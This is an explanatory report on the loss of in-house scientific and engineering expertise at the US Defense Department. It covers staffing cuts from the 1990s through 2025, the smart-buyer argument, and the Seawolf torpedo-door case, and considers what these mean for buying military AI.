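# The loss of in-house technical expertise at the US Defense Department and its effect on buying military AI

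## Who in the Pentagon has the technical knowledge to judge a purchase?

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) buys nearly all of its weapons, software and equipment from private companies. It needs people who can judge whether a product will work, whether the price is fair and whether the company has delivered what it promised. Some of these people work for contractors or for research centers outside government. Others are civilian or military employees of the government, and their scientific and engineering knowledge is called in-house technical expertise. Officials and scholars have argued since at least the 1960s about how much of this expertise the government needs. Critics now say that outsourcing, laboratory cuts and staff reductions have left the government with too little.

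The question is pressing for artificial intelligence because commercial firms develop most of it. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, according to Stanford University figures in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines the executive branch for Congress. A government engineer who has never built such a model must judge it largely on what the seller discloses and what the government's own tests can find.

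The Defense Department is called the "Department of War" in many recent official papers. President Trump authorized that name in September 2025 as a secondary title for correspondence, public communications and other non-statutory documents, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025). In July 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would put the name into law, according to the Associated Press's *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026).

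### One purchase, stage by stage

Acquisition is the Department's word for the process of defining, buying, testing, fielding and supporting equipment. Suppose the Army wants software that finds vehicles in drone video. A program manager runs the purchase and leads the program office, the government team responsible for buying and managing the system. At each stage, an official has to answer a question that is at least partly technical.

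A purchase starts with a requirement, a statement of what the military needs. Officers who represent the future users write it, and they need to know whether anyone can build it and whether a test could show that it works. "Find 95 percent of vehicles" is too vague, since the result depends on altitude, weather, camouflage and how many false alarms a soldier will tolerate. For two decades, a joint process called JCIDS identified and validated such needs across the armed services (Congressional Research Service). In January 2026 the Pentagon replaced it with a process that gives the individual services more authority (Bertuca 2026, *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process*). Congress wants the new process to seek solutions from industry instead of prescribing elaborate systems, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Acquisition Reform Legislative Summary*.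 That probably makes requirements quicker to write, but it also moves technical work to later stages, when someone has to compare products built around different ideas of the problem.

Next the contracting officer, who has the legal power to commit the government, issues a solicitation asking companies for offers. Engineers in the program office specify what bidders must demonstrate, on whose data, and what rights the Army will have to the software and the information behind it. Their judgement also affects the form of the deal, because choosing sensibly requires knowing how uncertain the engineering is. According to GAO, a fixed price suits a reasonably definite requirement, while a vaguer one may force the government to reimburse the company's costs. For research and prototypes, the Army can also use an other transaction agreement, a flexible arrangement mostly exempt from standard procurement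 rules.

Source selection is the formal comparison of proposals. A team of evaluators advises a source selection authority, who picks the winner. In smaller purchases, the contracting officer usually serves as that authority. The evaluators have to decide which of the bidders' claims to believe. A bidder that reports 97 percent accuracy for its model may have measured it on desert footage in clear weather. Evaluators who have trained such models will ask about the test conditions, but others may score the figure as reported.

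The contracting officer also negotiates the price, with help from cost analysts and auditors. Their calculations depend on an engineering judgement about whether the job needs the hours, computing power and specialists that the company lists. The Department of Defense's *Defense Acquisition Workforce Key Information* (2021) reports 1,492 cost estimators, about 1 percent of the acquisition staff, and 3,668 auditors.

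According to the Department of Defense (2025), government testers then design and run tests and evaluate the product's performance, reliability, cybersecurity and ability to work with other systems. In developmental testing, they check the software against its specification. In operational testing, a separate organization in each service checks whether ordinary soldiers can use it under realistic conditions.

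At acceptance, the contracting officer or an authorized representative agrees that the company has delivered what the contract called for. This is a narrow question, but it is harder to answer for software, because it involves checking whether the delivered version is the one that passed the test and whether it behaves the same way on the Army's own network.

Support is the longest stage of an acquisition, and a product support manager plans the maintenance and updates. The manager has to know whether the Army can repair or retrain the software itself or must go back to the vendor every time. With AI, the manager also has to watch for model drift, which is when a model becomes less reliable because the conditions it is used in have moved away from those in its training data. Congress elevated the manager's position in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, according to the law firm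 Greenberg Traurig.

The same act created portfolio acquisition executives, who oversee most of these stages. Each runs a group of related programs. Program managers report directly to these executives, who may trade cost, schedule and performance against one another (Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). The Army has six portfolio organizations, and the leader of each oversees requirements, science and technology, contracting, testing and support, according to the U.S. Army's *The Army's 2025 Acquisition Reforms Revolutionize Processes To Expedite Cutting-Edge Capabilities*. The U.S. Air Force converted its first five program executives to the new post in January 2026 and listed the rest by July.

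The Department of War's November 2025 *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* puts staff in contracting, testing and systems engineering directly under these executives. The Department also wants technical warrant holders, the engineers with formal authority to certify designs, to answer to program leaders. It blames delays and cost overruns in some programs on an excess of warrant holders "without sufficient expertise". That complaint is partly about a shortage of real experts, and the plan depends on finding experienced ones in every discipline. Another drawback is that an engineer who doubts a design will more often have to say so to the person whose schedule depends on it.

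### Researchers, program offices and outside advisers

Nearly all the officials in this chain belong to the acquisition workforce, which the Naval Postgraduate School puts at 166,000 people. Many of them are engineers. In April 2025, about 38 percent of the Army's acquisition staff worked in engineering and technical management, the largest field, compared with 28 percent in contracting. But engineers in program offices mostly manage other people's technical work, by reviewing designs, tracking faults and reading contractors' reports.

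The government scientists and engineers who do research themselves are a much smaller group. They work mainly in the defense laboratories, which number roughly 60, according to Senator Martin Heinrich. At a 2017 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (*Department of Defense Laboratories and Their Contributions to Military Operations and Readiness*, 2019), Heinrich said the laboratories' jobs included making the Department a "smart and technically informed buyer", as well as doing research and getting equipment quickly to the battlefield. Jeffery Holland, a former director of the Army's Engineer Research and Development Center, told the same hearing that the center had about 2,300 staff and a program worth $1 billion in fiscal 2016. Other military and civilian agencies paid for about half of that work, and at any time as many as 50 of the center's employees worked inside the organizations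 it served. Congress has given the main service laboratories special hiring and pay powers as Science and Technology Reinvention Laboratories (STRLs), but DefenseScoop reported that these laboratories recently lost about 14 percent of their staff.

Laboratory scientists advise the people who sign contracts but do not sign them themselves. The office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the laboratories' workforce and buildings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, while program offices answer to the services' acquisition chiefs. In *Maintaining the Government's Ability to Buy Smart*, Wong, Horn and colleagues (2000) found this arrangement generally effective in the Army, though in some cases communication had to go up one chain of command and down another to reach a scientist.

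Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) and university affiliated research centers (UARCs) are outside the government but work closely with it. Universities and non-profit companies run the Pentagon's centers under long-term agreements and accept limits on competing with industry in return for close access to the government's plans. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory is an FFRDC, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory is a UARC. The FFRDC model goes back to the Second World War, when the government mobilized civilian scientists and engineers. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes continuing worries about "mission creep" and competition with private firms. A 2026 review of the Pentagon's research enterprise covered government laboratories and both kinds of center. According to Air Force Times, its investigators visited 30 sites, about a third of the total, and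 called the enterprise "fundamentally sound", but criticized slow hiring and the lack of money for buildings.

Support contractors are private companies whose employees work in or for program offices. These employees analyze data, draft documents and sometimes help prepare the government's contract papers. They may know more than the officials they assist, but they cannot lawfully make the government's decision. Some of their employers also sell products to the Department.

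The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) gives an independent view late in the process. It oversees the realism of operational tests on major systems but does not choose products. It reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, so a service is not the only judge of its own program. GAO (2026) examined how a reorganization after a May 2025 memorandum has affected DOT&E's oversight. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office since 2022, sees more AI work than any single program office. To choose military AI purchases to examine, GAO's auditors reviewed a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities with the CDAO and the Pentagon's acquisition office.

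### The smart buyer and the yardstick

Defense officials use the term "smart buyer" for a customer that can specify its needs, judge competing offers and check what arrives. Wong and colleagues defined the technical part of this capability as in-house expertise that can "stand up to its industry counterparts" on the design, development and procurement of new systems. By that definition, the government has to know enough to argue with its suppliers and notice when an answer is wrong, even if they know more than it does about some things.

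Don DeYoung, a researcher at the National Defense University, made a more demanding version of the argument in 2009. He used the term "yardstick", borrowed from the writer H. L. Nieburg, for the collective competence of government scientists and engineers, against which officials can check a company's claims. DeYoung wanted advice that was technically authoritative, informed about the mission and accountable to the public. A company's engineers may well meet the first two conditions, but they cannot easily be accountable to the public while their employer is trying to win the contract. He placed the yardstick mainly in the laboratories, among people who do hands-on research and development, and distinguished them from the larger acquisition workforce that they advise.

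The case for hands-on work dates back to at least the early 1960s. Wernher von Braun, the rocket engineer who directed NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said in 1962 that the agency had to do some research and development itself, or "our own ability to establish standards and to evaluate the proposals" would fall below par, as would its ability to judge contractors' later performance. Harold Brown, then the Pentagon's research director, had made a related point in 1961. He thought it unwise to put a large project under a military user who could not tell whether what he wanted was feasible, or to "let the contractor be his own director".

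Someone who has built a similar system knows roughly how long it takes, where it tends to fail and which impressive results are easy to produce, but this knowledge becomes outdated. Wong and colleagues warned that if the laboratories contracted out too much research, government scientists would end up monitoring other people's work and steadily lose the ability to do it themselves. They noted that the Army Materiel Command was already contracting out about two-thirds of its science and technology budget.

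Von Braun ran a research center, so he had an interest in the conclusion, and the survey evidence supports him only in part. Wong and colleagues asked 55 people in Army research organizations, who either gave smart-buyer advice or used it, to rank four qualities of a smart buyer. General engineering experience came first and industrial experience last, with education and recent hands-on research in between, but no factor was far ahead of the others. Managers had picked the respondents, and the survey recorded opinions, not the results of purchases. Still, the ranking fits poorly with the idea that the knowledge needed to judge a purchase is found mainly in the laboratories. A good general engineer in a program office may help a buyer as much as a specialist who publishes research.

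Wong and colleagues were firmer about keeping the judgement inside government. They argued that a contractor acting as the smart buyer would be torn between its own finances and the military's needs. The government would lose institutional memory and its understanding of the users, and other companies would worry about their trade secrets. The Army sponsored the research, which is a reason for some caution, but the researchers worked at RAND's Arroyo Center, itself an Army FFRDC, so they were not defending government jobs of their own.

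They also found that the Army did little to reward smart buying. None of its 27 research and development achievement awards for 1996 was given for it, and neither were any of the 13 awards that the Communications-Electronics Command gave for that year. Laboratory scientists had a better chance of recognition if they published.

In 2000 Wong and colleagues nonetheless judged the Department a competent smart buyer, but their opinion article offered no measurement of purchasing results to support that judgment. To support their warning, they cited a fall in the number of Army scientists and engineers from 16,600 in 1991 to 14,330 at the end of 1998. Congress had already ordered further cuts to the acquisition workforce.

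## How much of that knowledge has the Pentagon lost, and when?

No single count covers the people who can judge a technical purchase, but there are partial counts of laboratory staff, of the acquisition workforce (the staff who run purchases), of all civilian employees, and of the share of laboratory work that goes to contractors. These counts have not risen and fallen together. Laboratory staff fell by more than a third in the 1990s. The acquisition workforce also shrank then, but it grew again after 2008. In 2025 the Department lost a tenth of its civilian employees.

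### The Bell Report and the rebuilding of the laboratories

Concern about losing in-house expertise is older than any of these counts. In the 1950s the government contracted out more and more of its research, encouraged by the Hoover Commission, a panel on reorganizing the executive branch. By 1958 President Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee had concluded that extreme reliance on contracts was damaging morale at government laboratories. President Kennedy took office after several contracting scandals, with little sign that outsourcing had made the government more efficient. He asked his budget director, David Bell, to lead a review. Bell's panel included the Secretary of Defense, the president's science adviser and the heads of NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Civil Service Commission.

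The central finding of the panel's April 1962 report, known as the Bell Report, was that the government should "never lose a strong internal competence in research and development", however heavily it relied on contractors. The report did not call for an end to contracting. Kennedy had specifically asked the panel to examine whether officials could still review contractors' work.

The government then raised salary scales and let agencies create as many research posts as they needed in the top three civil service grades. Agencies could also start exceptional recruits above the bottom step of a grade. The laboratories got more money for research of their own choosing, and much more for buildings. The Naval Research Laboratory received $166 million for construction between 1963 and 1968, more than the $154 million it received over the next four decades (both in 2008 dollars). In 1971 a Pentagon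 task group judged that the laboratories had become significantly better at attracting first-class people. The Pentagon was assessing its own reform, but the Naval Research Laboratory figures at least confirm the increase in construction funding there. The Pentagon strengthened its technical staff in the same decade that it closed or realigned hundreds of bases.

### Contracting out and the cuts of the 1990s

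Work then shifted back toward contractors. According to reports by the Pentagon's research office, Navy laboratories contracted out 26 percent of their work in 1969 and 50 percent in 2000. In the Army's laboratories, the share rose from 38 to 65 percent.

These percentages measure work, not people. If a laboratory's budget doubles and it contracts out all of the increase, its own scientists do as much research as before, even though their share has halved. But they spend more of their time on supervision. Walter Morrow, a former director of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, wrote early in George W. Bush's presidency that laboratory staff had to oversee much of the research that industry and universities did for the Pentagon, so their managerial burden grew while their numbers fell. He estimated that perhaps 20 percent of the defense science and technology budget went to the service laboratories,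 which passed on part of it.

In 1996 two reports by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, predicted savings of 30 to 40 percent from outsourcing federal work. One advised the Department to privatize its laboratory facilities and expected companies to compete hard for them, "particularly if they come fully equipped". The board argued that market forces would put the same resources to better use, a common view at a time when companies were cutting costs with information technology and both political parties were frustrated with the federal bureaucracy. In 1997 Congress's auditors found that the board's estimate of $6 billion in annual savings was too high by as much as $4 billion. However, their audit was about logistics, so it is weak evidence that a private owner would have run a laboratory badly.

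The government kept most of the laboratories, but with far fewer people. Defense Manpower Data Center records show that laboratory personnel fell 36 percent between 1990 and 2000, largely because of base closures. Morrow, using Defense Science Board figures, reported a fall from a peak of about 23,000 in the 1980s to about 14,400. The two counts start at different dates and may not cover the same sites, but both show a loss of more than a third.

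The loss of scientists was probably smaller than that. According to Morrow, the laboratories protected their professionals and cut support staff more deeply. The Army figures that Wong and colleagues cited fit this account, showing a fall of only about 14 percent in scientists and engineers between 1991 and 1998. But scientists get less done without technicians. Civil service rules protected seniority, so the cuts fell mostly on younger staff. Government salaries made it very hard to replace them with recent graduates who knew the newest technologies, and the average age of the professional staff rose steadily.

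Morrow had spent his career at a laboratory outside the government and wanted the service laboratories to draw more staff from the private sector, so he was not defending federal jobs. But his account of the service laboratories' decline supported the case for the kind of institution he had run.

The staff who managed purchases shrank faster still. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in February 2000 that the Department's acquisition organizations had gone from about 460,000 people in 1990 to about 230,000 in 1999, while the number of contract actions rose by about 12 percent. Some of the cuts were justified because the military was buying fewer large weapons after the Cold War. But a small purchase can need as much technical judgement as a large one, and nothing in the inspector general's figures suggests that the need for such judgement fell by half.

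### The 2005 base closures

The fifth round of base closures since the late 1980s came in 2005. Under the law, the Pentagon proposes a list of bases to close and an independent commission reviews it. The Secretary of Defense must use a 20-year plan for the size of the armed forces to draw up the list. This requirement is meant to stop the Department from cutting something it will need later.

A Pentagon group studying the technical sites counted the many contractors who worked inside the laboratories, whom earlier rounds of closures had ignored. It found an average of only 7.8 percent excess capacity for 2001 to 2003, and 4.4 percent for 2003 alone. It also projected a future shortage. The projections appeared in a draft report in May 2005 but not in the final version that went to the commission nine days later, as New Jersey's Asbury Park Press revealed in 2007. The commission approved laboratory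 closures without seeing the projections.

One of the closures was Fort Monmouth in New Jersey, a center for Army communications and electronics. The Army moved the work to Aberdeen, Maryland. By 2008 the estimated cost had more than doubled, and the Army faced up to 13 more years of work to rebuild the capability it had broken up. When a base closes, engineers who do not want to move can retire or take jobs with local companies. The government can therefore lose more knowledge than a staffing table would suggest, because their posts still exist at the new site and newcomers may fill them.

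### Regrowth after 2008

The buying offices then began to grow again. Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced in April 2009 that the Department would add 20,000 acquisition staff by 2015, partly by insourcing, or moving work from contractors to government employees. GAO reported in 2015 that the acquisition workforce had grown 21 percent, from about 126,000 people in September 2008 to about 153,000 in March 2015. The Naval Postgraduate School's figure of 166,000 is higher still.

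The inspector general's 230,000 isn't comparable with these numbers because it includes everyone who worked for an acquisition organization, whatever they did there, while the later series covers only people in designated acquisition posts. Taken separately, the two series show a deep cut in the 1990s and a substantial recovery after 2008. During the recovery, the Department beat its overall growth target, but some fields, including engineering, missed theirs.

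The civilian workforce as a whole was not shrinking before 2025 either. The Department budgeted for 811,581 full-time civilian posts in fiscal 2022 and 820,286 in fiscal 2025. This growth counts against describing the period since the Cold War as one long decline, although absolute numbers may be the wrong measure.

### A smaller share of the country's scientists

Timothy Coffey, who directed the Naval Research Laboratory from 1982 to 2001, made that argument in *Chance favors only the prepared mind* (2013). He put the Department's scientists and engineers at about 130,000. About a third worked in the laboratories, and most of the others worked at test ranges, in operational test agencies and in the acquisition workforce. Their number had risen and fallen with the defense budget over the decades, while the national pool of scientists and engineers had grown to 5.4 million. The Pentagon employed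 about 7 percent of that pool in 1960 and about 2 percent half a century later, and Coffey expected the share to keep falling.

The share matters in this argument because new scientific fields keep emerging. A buyer that keeps the same number of engineers can still fall short, because it needs people who understand each new subject as well as propulsion, armor and radar. In a 2008 study, Coffey warned that the Department would eventually be unable to stay competent in new fields while keeping up the traditional ones.

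To employ 7 percent of the 5.4 million, the Pentagon would have needed about 380,000 scientists and engineers, nearly three times as many as it had. Hardly anyone would defend such a number, which is a weakness in the argument. The Department needs enough experts to cover the subjects in which it buys, and much of the national pool works on products the military will never buy. Statisticians may also have defined a scientist or engineer differently in 1960. Still, the falling share is a useful indicator for technologies that develop mainly outside defense, such as AI, because the number of sellers, products and claims to check grows with the commercial industry.

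### The losses of 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration set out to cut the Pentagon's civilian staff by 5 to 8 percent. Under a deferred resignation program, employees agreed to leave by a set date, usually September 30, and most stayed on paid leave until then. The government offered this to federal workers in January, and the Pentagon added its own version in March, along with early retirement. The Pentagon also froze civilian hiring and ordered the dismissal of many probationary employees.

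Two figures for the result are in circulation, and both are right: 110,000 is the number of civilians who left, and 78,000 is the net loss after hiring. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026), published in May, reports 793,155 civilians on January 1, 2025 and 714,780 a year later, a net loss of 78,375, or 9.9 percent. The Department hired 33,781 civilians during the year, so about 112,000 must have left, or 14 percent of the starting workforce. Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* (2026) gives rounded figures of 110,000 departures and some 30,000 hires.

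The larger number overstates how unusual the departures were, because tens of thousands of civilians leave the Department every year. GAO compared 2025 with the average for 2016 to 2024. About 14,400 fewer people than usual left from January to August, apparently because some employees who had planned to go waited for a better offer. About 33,800 more than usual left from September to December. Over the whole year, departures were only about 19,000 above normal, while hiring was about 59,500 below normal. By these figures, reduced hiring accounted for about three-quarters of the shrinkage. The Department dismissed about 1,573 probationary employees in 2025, slightly fewer than the yearly average of 1,690.

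The loss of technical knowledge depends on who left. By the end of 2025, 46,229 people had gone under the deferred resignation programs. Another count shows 6,650 early retirements, compared with 2,030 in the previous nine years combined. Early retirement normally requires at least 20 years of service, so these people had long experience. The loss from missing recruits takes longer to notice. New graduates bring the newest methods, and a year without them probably hurts most in a field as young as modern AI.

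GAO's total includes schoolteachers, hospital staff and military grocery store employees, and none of these figures counts engineers alone. The Pentagon also fared no worse than the rest of the government. The workforce across 22 agencies fell by nearly 256,000, or over 11 percent, in 2025, according to another GAO review covered by DefenseScoop (2026).

### Cuts without an analysis of their effects

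The Pentagon did not establish in advance which knowledge it could do without. Federal law bars the Secretary of Defense from cutting budgeted civilian posts without analyzing the effect on seven things, including workload, readiness and full cost. GAO examined 12 Defense Department organizations and found that some may not have fully addressed these effects before letting people go. Guidance for the government-wide resignation offer did not mention the requirement. Pentagon officials told GAO that the law covered the resignation programs but not the hiring freeze or the dismissal of probationary staff. If they are right, the law required no analysis for the measure that accounted for most of the reduction.

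Air Force and Space Force officials told GAO that the deadlines for the first resignation offer were too short for proper planning. About 550 Army employees on the list of applicants said they had never applied. Navy guidance required the service to eliminate one post for every employee who applied to leave, even if it refused the application. Under that rule, the number of posts cut depends on how many people apply, not on how much work there is.

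The Defense Contract Audit Agency, whose auditors check what contractors charge, is one example of how this affected purchasing. The agency got its auditors exempted from the first resignation offer. It did not seek an exemption from the second, because the Secretary had said exemptions should be rare and auditors make up a large share of its staff. Between March and August 2025 it repeatedly asked to hire auditors despite the hiring freeze. In August it asked for 40 and warned of financial losses if audits fell behind.

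Officials from eight of the 12 organizations also reported measurable benefits to GAO, such as a better organized workforce, while officials from nine reported problems, including the loss of institutional knowledge. GAO held these interviews between June and September 2025, before most of the departures took effect, so they provide little evidence about long-term effects. The Department had no plan to collect lessons from the cuts, but agreed with GAO's recommendation to make one. Congress has since extended the requirement for an analysis to any reduction of 50 or more employees outside the normal budget process.

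### Laboratories and buying offices

The clearest evidence on scientific staff comes from the *Defense Research Enterprise Review*, which the Pentagon's research and engineering office published in June 2026. The laboratories with special hiring and pay powers, known as STRLs, had together lost about 14 percent of their employees, and nearly every one had lost a significant number. According to DefenseScoop, the reviewers called much of the loss "indiscriminate" because laboratory directors had not chosen who left. The reviewers blamed the hiring freeze, the resignation program, a lapse in government funding and the laboratories' inability to make full use of the powers Congress had given them.

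Whether the laboratories lost staff faster than the rest of the Department depends on how the reviewers calculated the 14 percent figure. If it is a net figure, the laboratories shrank considerably faster than the civilian workforce as a whole, which shrank by 9.9 percent. If it counts only departures, they lost people at about the same rate as everyone else. Even then, the loss was fast compared with the 1990s, when the 36 percent fall averaged a little over 4 percent a year.

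The reviewers wrote that the remaining staff had "unsustainable workloads" and were relying on long hours to get new equipment into use. They warned that the consequences for national defense could be grave unless policy changed quickly. Their criticism is more credible because they were officials of the same administration that had ordered the cuts. But their office supervises the laboratories, and much of its evidence came from organizations with a reason to ask for more staff and money.

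Figures for individual research offices are less complete. Zhang (2026), in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*, found that the Office of Naval Research had lost more than 400 people, or about 14 percent, but called the changes to the Defense Department's scientific staff as a whole "less clear". Across the federal government, the number of employees in the physical sciences fell 12 percent between 2024 and 2025, after falling 8 percent over the previous 26 years.

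In August 2025 the Pentagon reduced the Defense Technical Information Center, which gives laboratory scientists access to past military research, to 40 employees. Government Executive (2025) reported a cut of nearly 80 percent from the 193 employees the center had in September 2024. DefenseScoop's *Trump administration shrinks Defense Technical Information Center staff from 154 to 40* (2025) started from 154, which gives a cut of 74 percent. The difference may be people who had already left.

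Evidence about the buying offices comes more from testimony than from data. In May 2025, the Space Force's chief, General Chance Saltzman, told lawmakers that the service had taken a 14 percent cut to its civilian workforce. That November, its acting acquisition executive, Major General Stephen Purdy, said that it barely had enough people to do its existing buying work, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Purdy*. At the time, the Pentagon was also asking those people to carry out a major acquisition reform.

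Air Force program leaders described their loss of talent as "substantial" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Major Acquisition Programs Have Lost ‘Substantial’ Talent, Leaders Say*. One of them, Kirkwood, said many experienced leaders had reached retirement age, which the service had expected and which she called normal. She thought the resignation offer had perhaps persuaded more of them to leave than otherwise would have. Another, Burse, said it would take a while to work out a hiring strategy to fill the gaps. Senior officials who want more staff have an interest in reporting such losses, but this account is more convincing because Kirkwood attributed part of the loss to age.

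Replacing people was still difficult in 2026. The hiring freeze remained in force in January, the last month in GAO's monthly series, although officials expected to lift it once new hiring committees were in place. Defense News reported that the slow hiring the June review criticized also put off younger skilled candidates. The New York Times, in an article the Montana news site MATR reposted as *How Trump Is Dismantling America's Scientific Research Machine* (2026), pointed to another obstacle in the review, President Trump's demand that agencies screen new employees for loyalty to his goals.

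### The main counts side by side

| What was counted | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Navy laboratory work on contract | 1969 to 2000 | 26% to 50% | Pentagon research office |
| Share of Army laboratory work on contract | 1969 to 2000 | 38% to 65% | Pentagon research office |
| All staff of the service laboratories | 1980s peak to about 2000 | 23,000 to 14,400 | Morrow |
| All laboratory personnel | 1990 to 2000 | down 36% | Defense Manpower Data Center |
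| Army scientists and engineers | 1991 to 1998 | 16,600 to 14,330 | Wong and colleagues |
| Everyone in acquisition organizations | 1990 to 1999 | 460,000 to 230,000 | Pentagon inspector general |
| People in designated acquisition posts | 2008 to 2015 | 126,000 to 153,000 | GAO, 2015 |
| Pentagon share of US scientists and engineers | 1960 to about 2012 | 7% to 2% | Coffey |
| All defense civilians | January 2025 to January 2026 | 793,155 to 714,780 | GAO |
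| STRL staff | reported June 2026 | down about 14% | Pentagon review, in DefenseScoop |

The rows cannot be read as a single trend because their categories overlap and change. Wong and colleagues counted 14,330 scientists and engineers in the Army alone, while Morrow counted 14,400 laboratory staff of all kinds across all the services. Coffey's figures imply about 43,000 laboratory scientists and engineers, three times Morrow's count of all staff. The most likely explanation is that "laboratory" sometimes means only research organizations and sometimes also includes the large engineering centers that support ships, aircraft and weapons.

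The size of the loss also depends on the starting year. Coffey put the Department's civilian workforce at about 718,000 in 2013, close to GAO's figure for January 2026. If the two counts cover roughly the same people, the 2025 cuts sharply reversed the workforce's growth since 2013 but did not bring it to an unprecedented low.

### Is "hollowing" the right word?

Critics who speak of a "hollowing" of the Pentagon's expertise mean that the organization remains but has lost its technical knowledge. Staff numbers cannot prove this, because a laboratory can lose a tenth of its people without losing its best engineers, or fill every post with people who only manage contracts.

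There is little direct evidence on quality, and it conflicts. Around 2000 Morrow thought the service laboratories had fallen behind industry and university laboratories in breakthroughs, technical papers, professional recognition and elections to the National Academy of Engineering. In *DoD Labs*, Williams and Fischer likewise describe an aging workforce, difficulty competing for new scientists and a loss of research prominence. Coffey's conclusion in 2013 was more favorable. He compared three government research institutions with six non-profit ones that employed contractor staff, using measures such as academy memberships, Nobel prizes and peer-reviewed publications, and found that the federal scientists' standing was at least as high.

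Coffey's comparison shows that the government can employ first-rate scientists, but three institutions are too small a selection to show that the typical defense laboratory does. Academic honors also don't reliably indicate whether someone can spot a flaw in a contractor's design. All of this evidence measures research and leaves out the advice that researchers give to buyers.

The June 2026 review's conclusion that the research enterprise is "fundamentally sound" is hard to reconcile with the strongest claims that the Pentagon has lost its technical expertise. The investigators found no case for closing or merging institutions, and found that laboratories and affiliated research centers were still getting useful equipment to troops, including for the 2026 operation against Iran. But their conclusion also covers the centers outside government, so the government's own laboratories could have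 weakened even if the enterprise as a whole is sound.

The same investigators described the buildings and test equipment as "deteriorating". The average laboratory building is more than 45 years old, and the services keep postponing replacements to pay for more immediate needs. Some sites nevertheless have excess capacity, according to Aerospace America, so part of the problem is that the Department has the wrong facilities. Scientists who cannot run modern experiments in these facilities lose the hands-on practice that is supposed to make their advice valuable.

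The figures therefore do not support the term "hollowing" for the Department as a whole. The term better describes particular losses, such as the departure of young scientists from the laboratories in the 1990s and the loss of experienced staff and shortage of recruits in 2025. The Department cannot easily count even losses like these in AI. The reviewers found that one organization may label its work "AI Agent Development" while another calls the same kind of work "Autonomy and Teaming" or "Human-Machine Teaming". They concluded that such titles did not show how deep the work went.

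## How does a shortage of engineers lead to bad purchases?

A company that offers the Pentagon a new system usually knows far more about it than the officials deciding whether to buy it. The company's engineers have built the prototype, watched it fail and repaired it, while the officials have a written proposal and perhaps a demonstration the company arranged. Economists call this gap information asymmetry. Government engineers can narrow it at every stage of a purchase, and without them one mistake tends to lead to another.

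### From a bad requirement to a dependent buyer

Suppose the Army wants radios that keep a data network running among moving vehicles. Officials who know little about networks may ask for a range and data speed that no radio of the required size can achieve. Or they may ask a company what is possible and copy the answer into the requirement, which fits that company's product and excludes its rivals.

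One bidder for a radio contract might admit to three unsolved problems and ask for seven years, while another promises the radios in four. An engineer who has worked on similar radios would ask the faster bidder how it had solved those problems. Evaluators who do not understand the problems will probably prefer the shorter schedule. Companies then learn that admitting problems loses competitions, which harms later purchases too. The faster bidder may not be lying. Engineers are often too optimistic about their own designs, and evaluators without technical knowledge tend to favor the most optimistic bid.

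The same ignorance weakens the government in price negotiations, because auditors alone cannot judge how many engineers the job needs. Once development begins, a program office that cannot assess the design has to judge progress by documents and meetings. It learns of serious defects only in testing, when repairs are expensive.

Late discovery is a common problem in weapons programs. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) reports that development costs grew by about 28 percent for 26 programs that had completed development. Almost 20 percentage points of that growth came after the critical design review, the meeting that should settle the design. GAO explained that most programs held the review too early and then found problems when they built and tested prototypes. It did not compare programs with many engineers to programs with few, so these figures show only that late discovery is expensive.

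By the time the defects appear, the company understands the system better than anyone in government. The program office has to ask the company how serious the delay is, whether the repair will work and what to buy next. The company also gains experience from the work, so the gap in expertise is wider when the next purchase begins. Competition gives the buyer some protection, but mostly before it signs a contract, because changing suppliers halfway through development can mean starting again.

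### The Seawolf's torpedo doors

The USS Seawolf, a Navy attack submarine of the 1990s, had larger torpedo tubes than earlier submarines. The doors at each end of a torpedo tube were usually made of steel. The contractors wanted something as strong as steel at half the weight, so they chose a titanium alloy, and the Navy's program office approved it. But the alloy was brittle under certain conditions. Some titanium alloys suffer from stress corrosion cracking, in which metal under tension cracks in a corrosive environment such as seawater, and the cracking can be fast enough to see as it happens.

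Navy scientists had known about this since the 1960s. In 1965, Brown reported that samples of one titanium alloy that already had small cracks were susceptible to stress-corrosion cracking in seawater at room temperature. *Stress-corrosion cracking characteristics of alloys of titanium in salt water* (Judy and Goode, 1967), from the Naval Research Laboratory, then covered a range of alloys. Two months later, *Metallurgical Characteristics of High Strength Structural Materials* (Goode, Huber and colleagues, 1967) reported more salt-water tests and a possible remedy. Heating susceptible alloys in a vacuum made them almost immune.

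The National Bureau of Standards also studied this cracking in a common titanium alloy, in work connected with the Navy's ship research center. *Stress-Corrosion Behavior of Ti-6Al-4V Alloy in a Synthetic Sea Water Environment* described the problem as several years old and noted that cracking required a large and sharp enough flaw as well as sufficient stress. Titanium could still be suitable for a submarine, but a buyer should have the particular alloy tested in seawater first. Brown wrote in 1969 that "no prudent program manager" would plan to use a new material at risk of such cracking without testing it properly.

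The program office did not ask the laboratory about the doors. The mistake came to light by chance during construction, when a hinge pin broke as workers straightened it in a hydraulic press. The pin was made of the same alloy as the muzzle door. The Navy quickly assembled a panel of its own scientists, who concluded in 1996 that the contractor had put a material at risk of "unstable, catastrophic failure" at the boundary of the pressure hull. They also proposed a better process for selecting materials. The Navy adopted the panel's proposals and said these had contributed to the submarine's safety.

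The best-known account of the case comes from a supporter of the defense laboratories, who had a reason to tell it. The reports from the 1960s confirm that the Navy had the knowledge, but the claim that nobody consulted the laboratory rests mainly on his account.

Even if he is right, the case does not fit the usual information-gap argument very well. The contractors seem to have been as ignorant of the danger as the program office, and nothing suggests that they hid it. The best-informed people worked for the government. More engineers in the program office would have helped only if one of them had known enough to call the laboratory. No program office can employ a specialist in every branch of metallurgy, so it needs a reliable way to find specialists elsewhere. The number of government engineers still matters, because a laboratory that has lost its corrosion experts cannot give that help.

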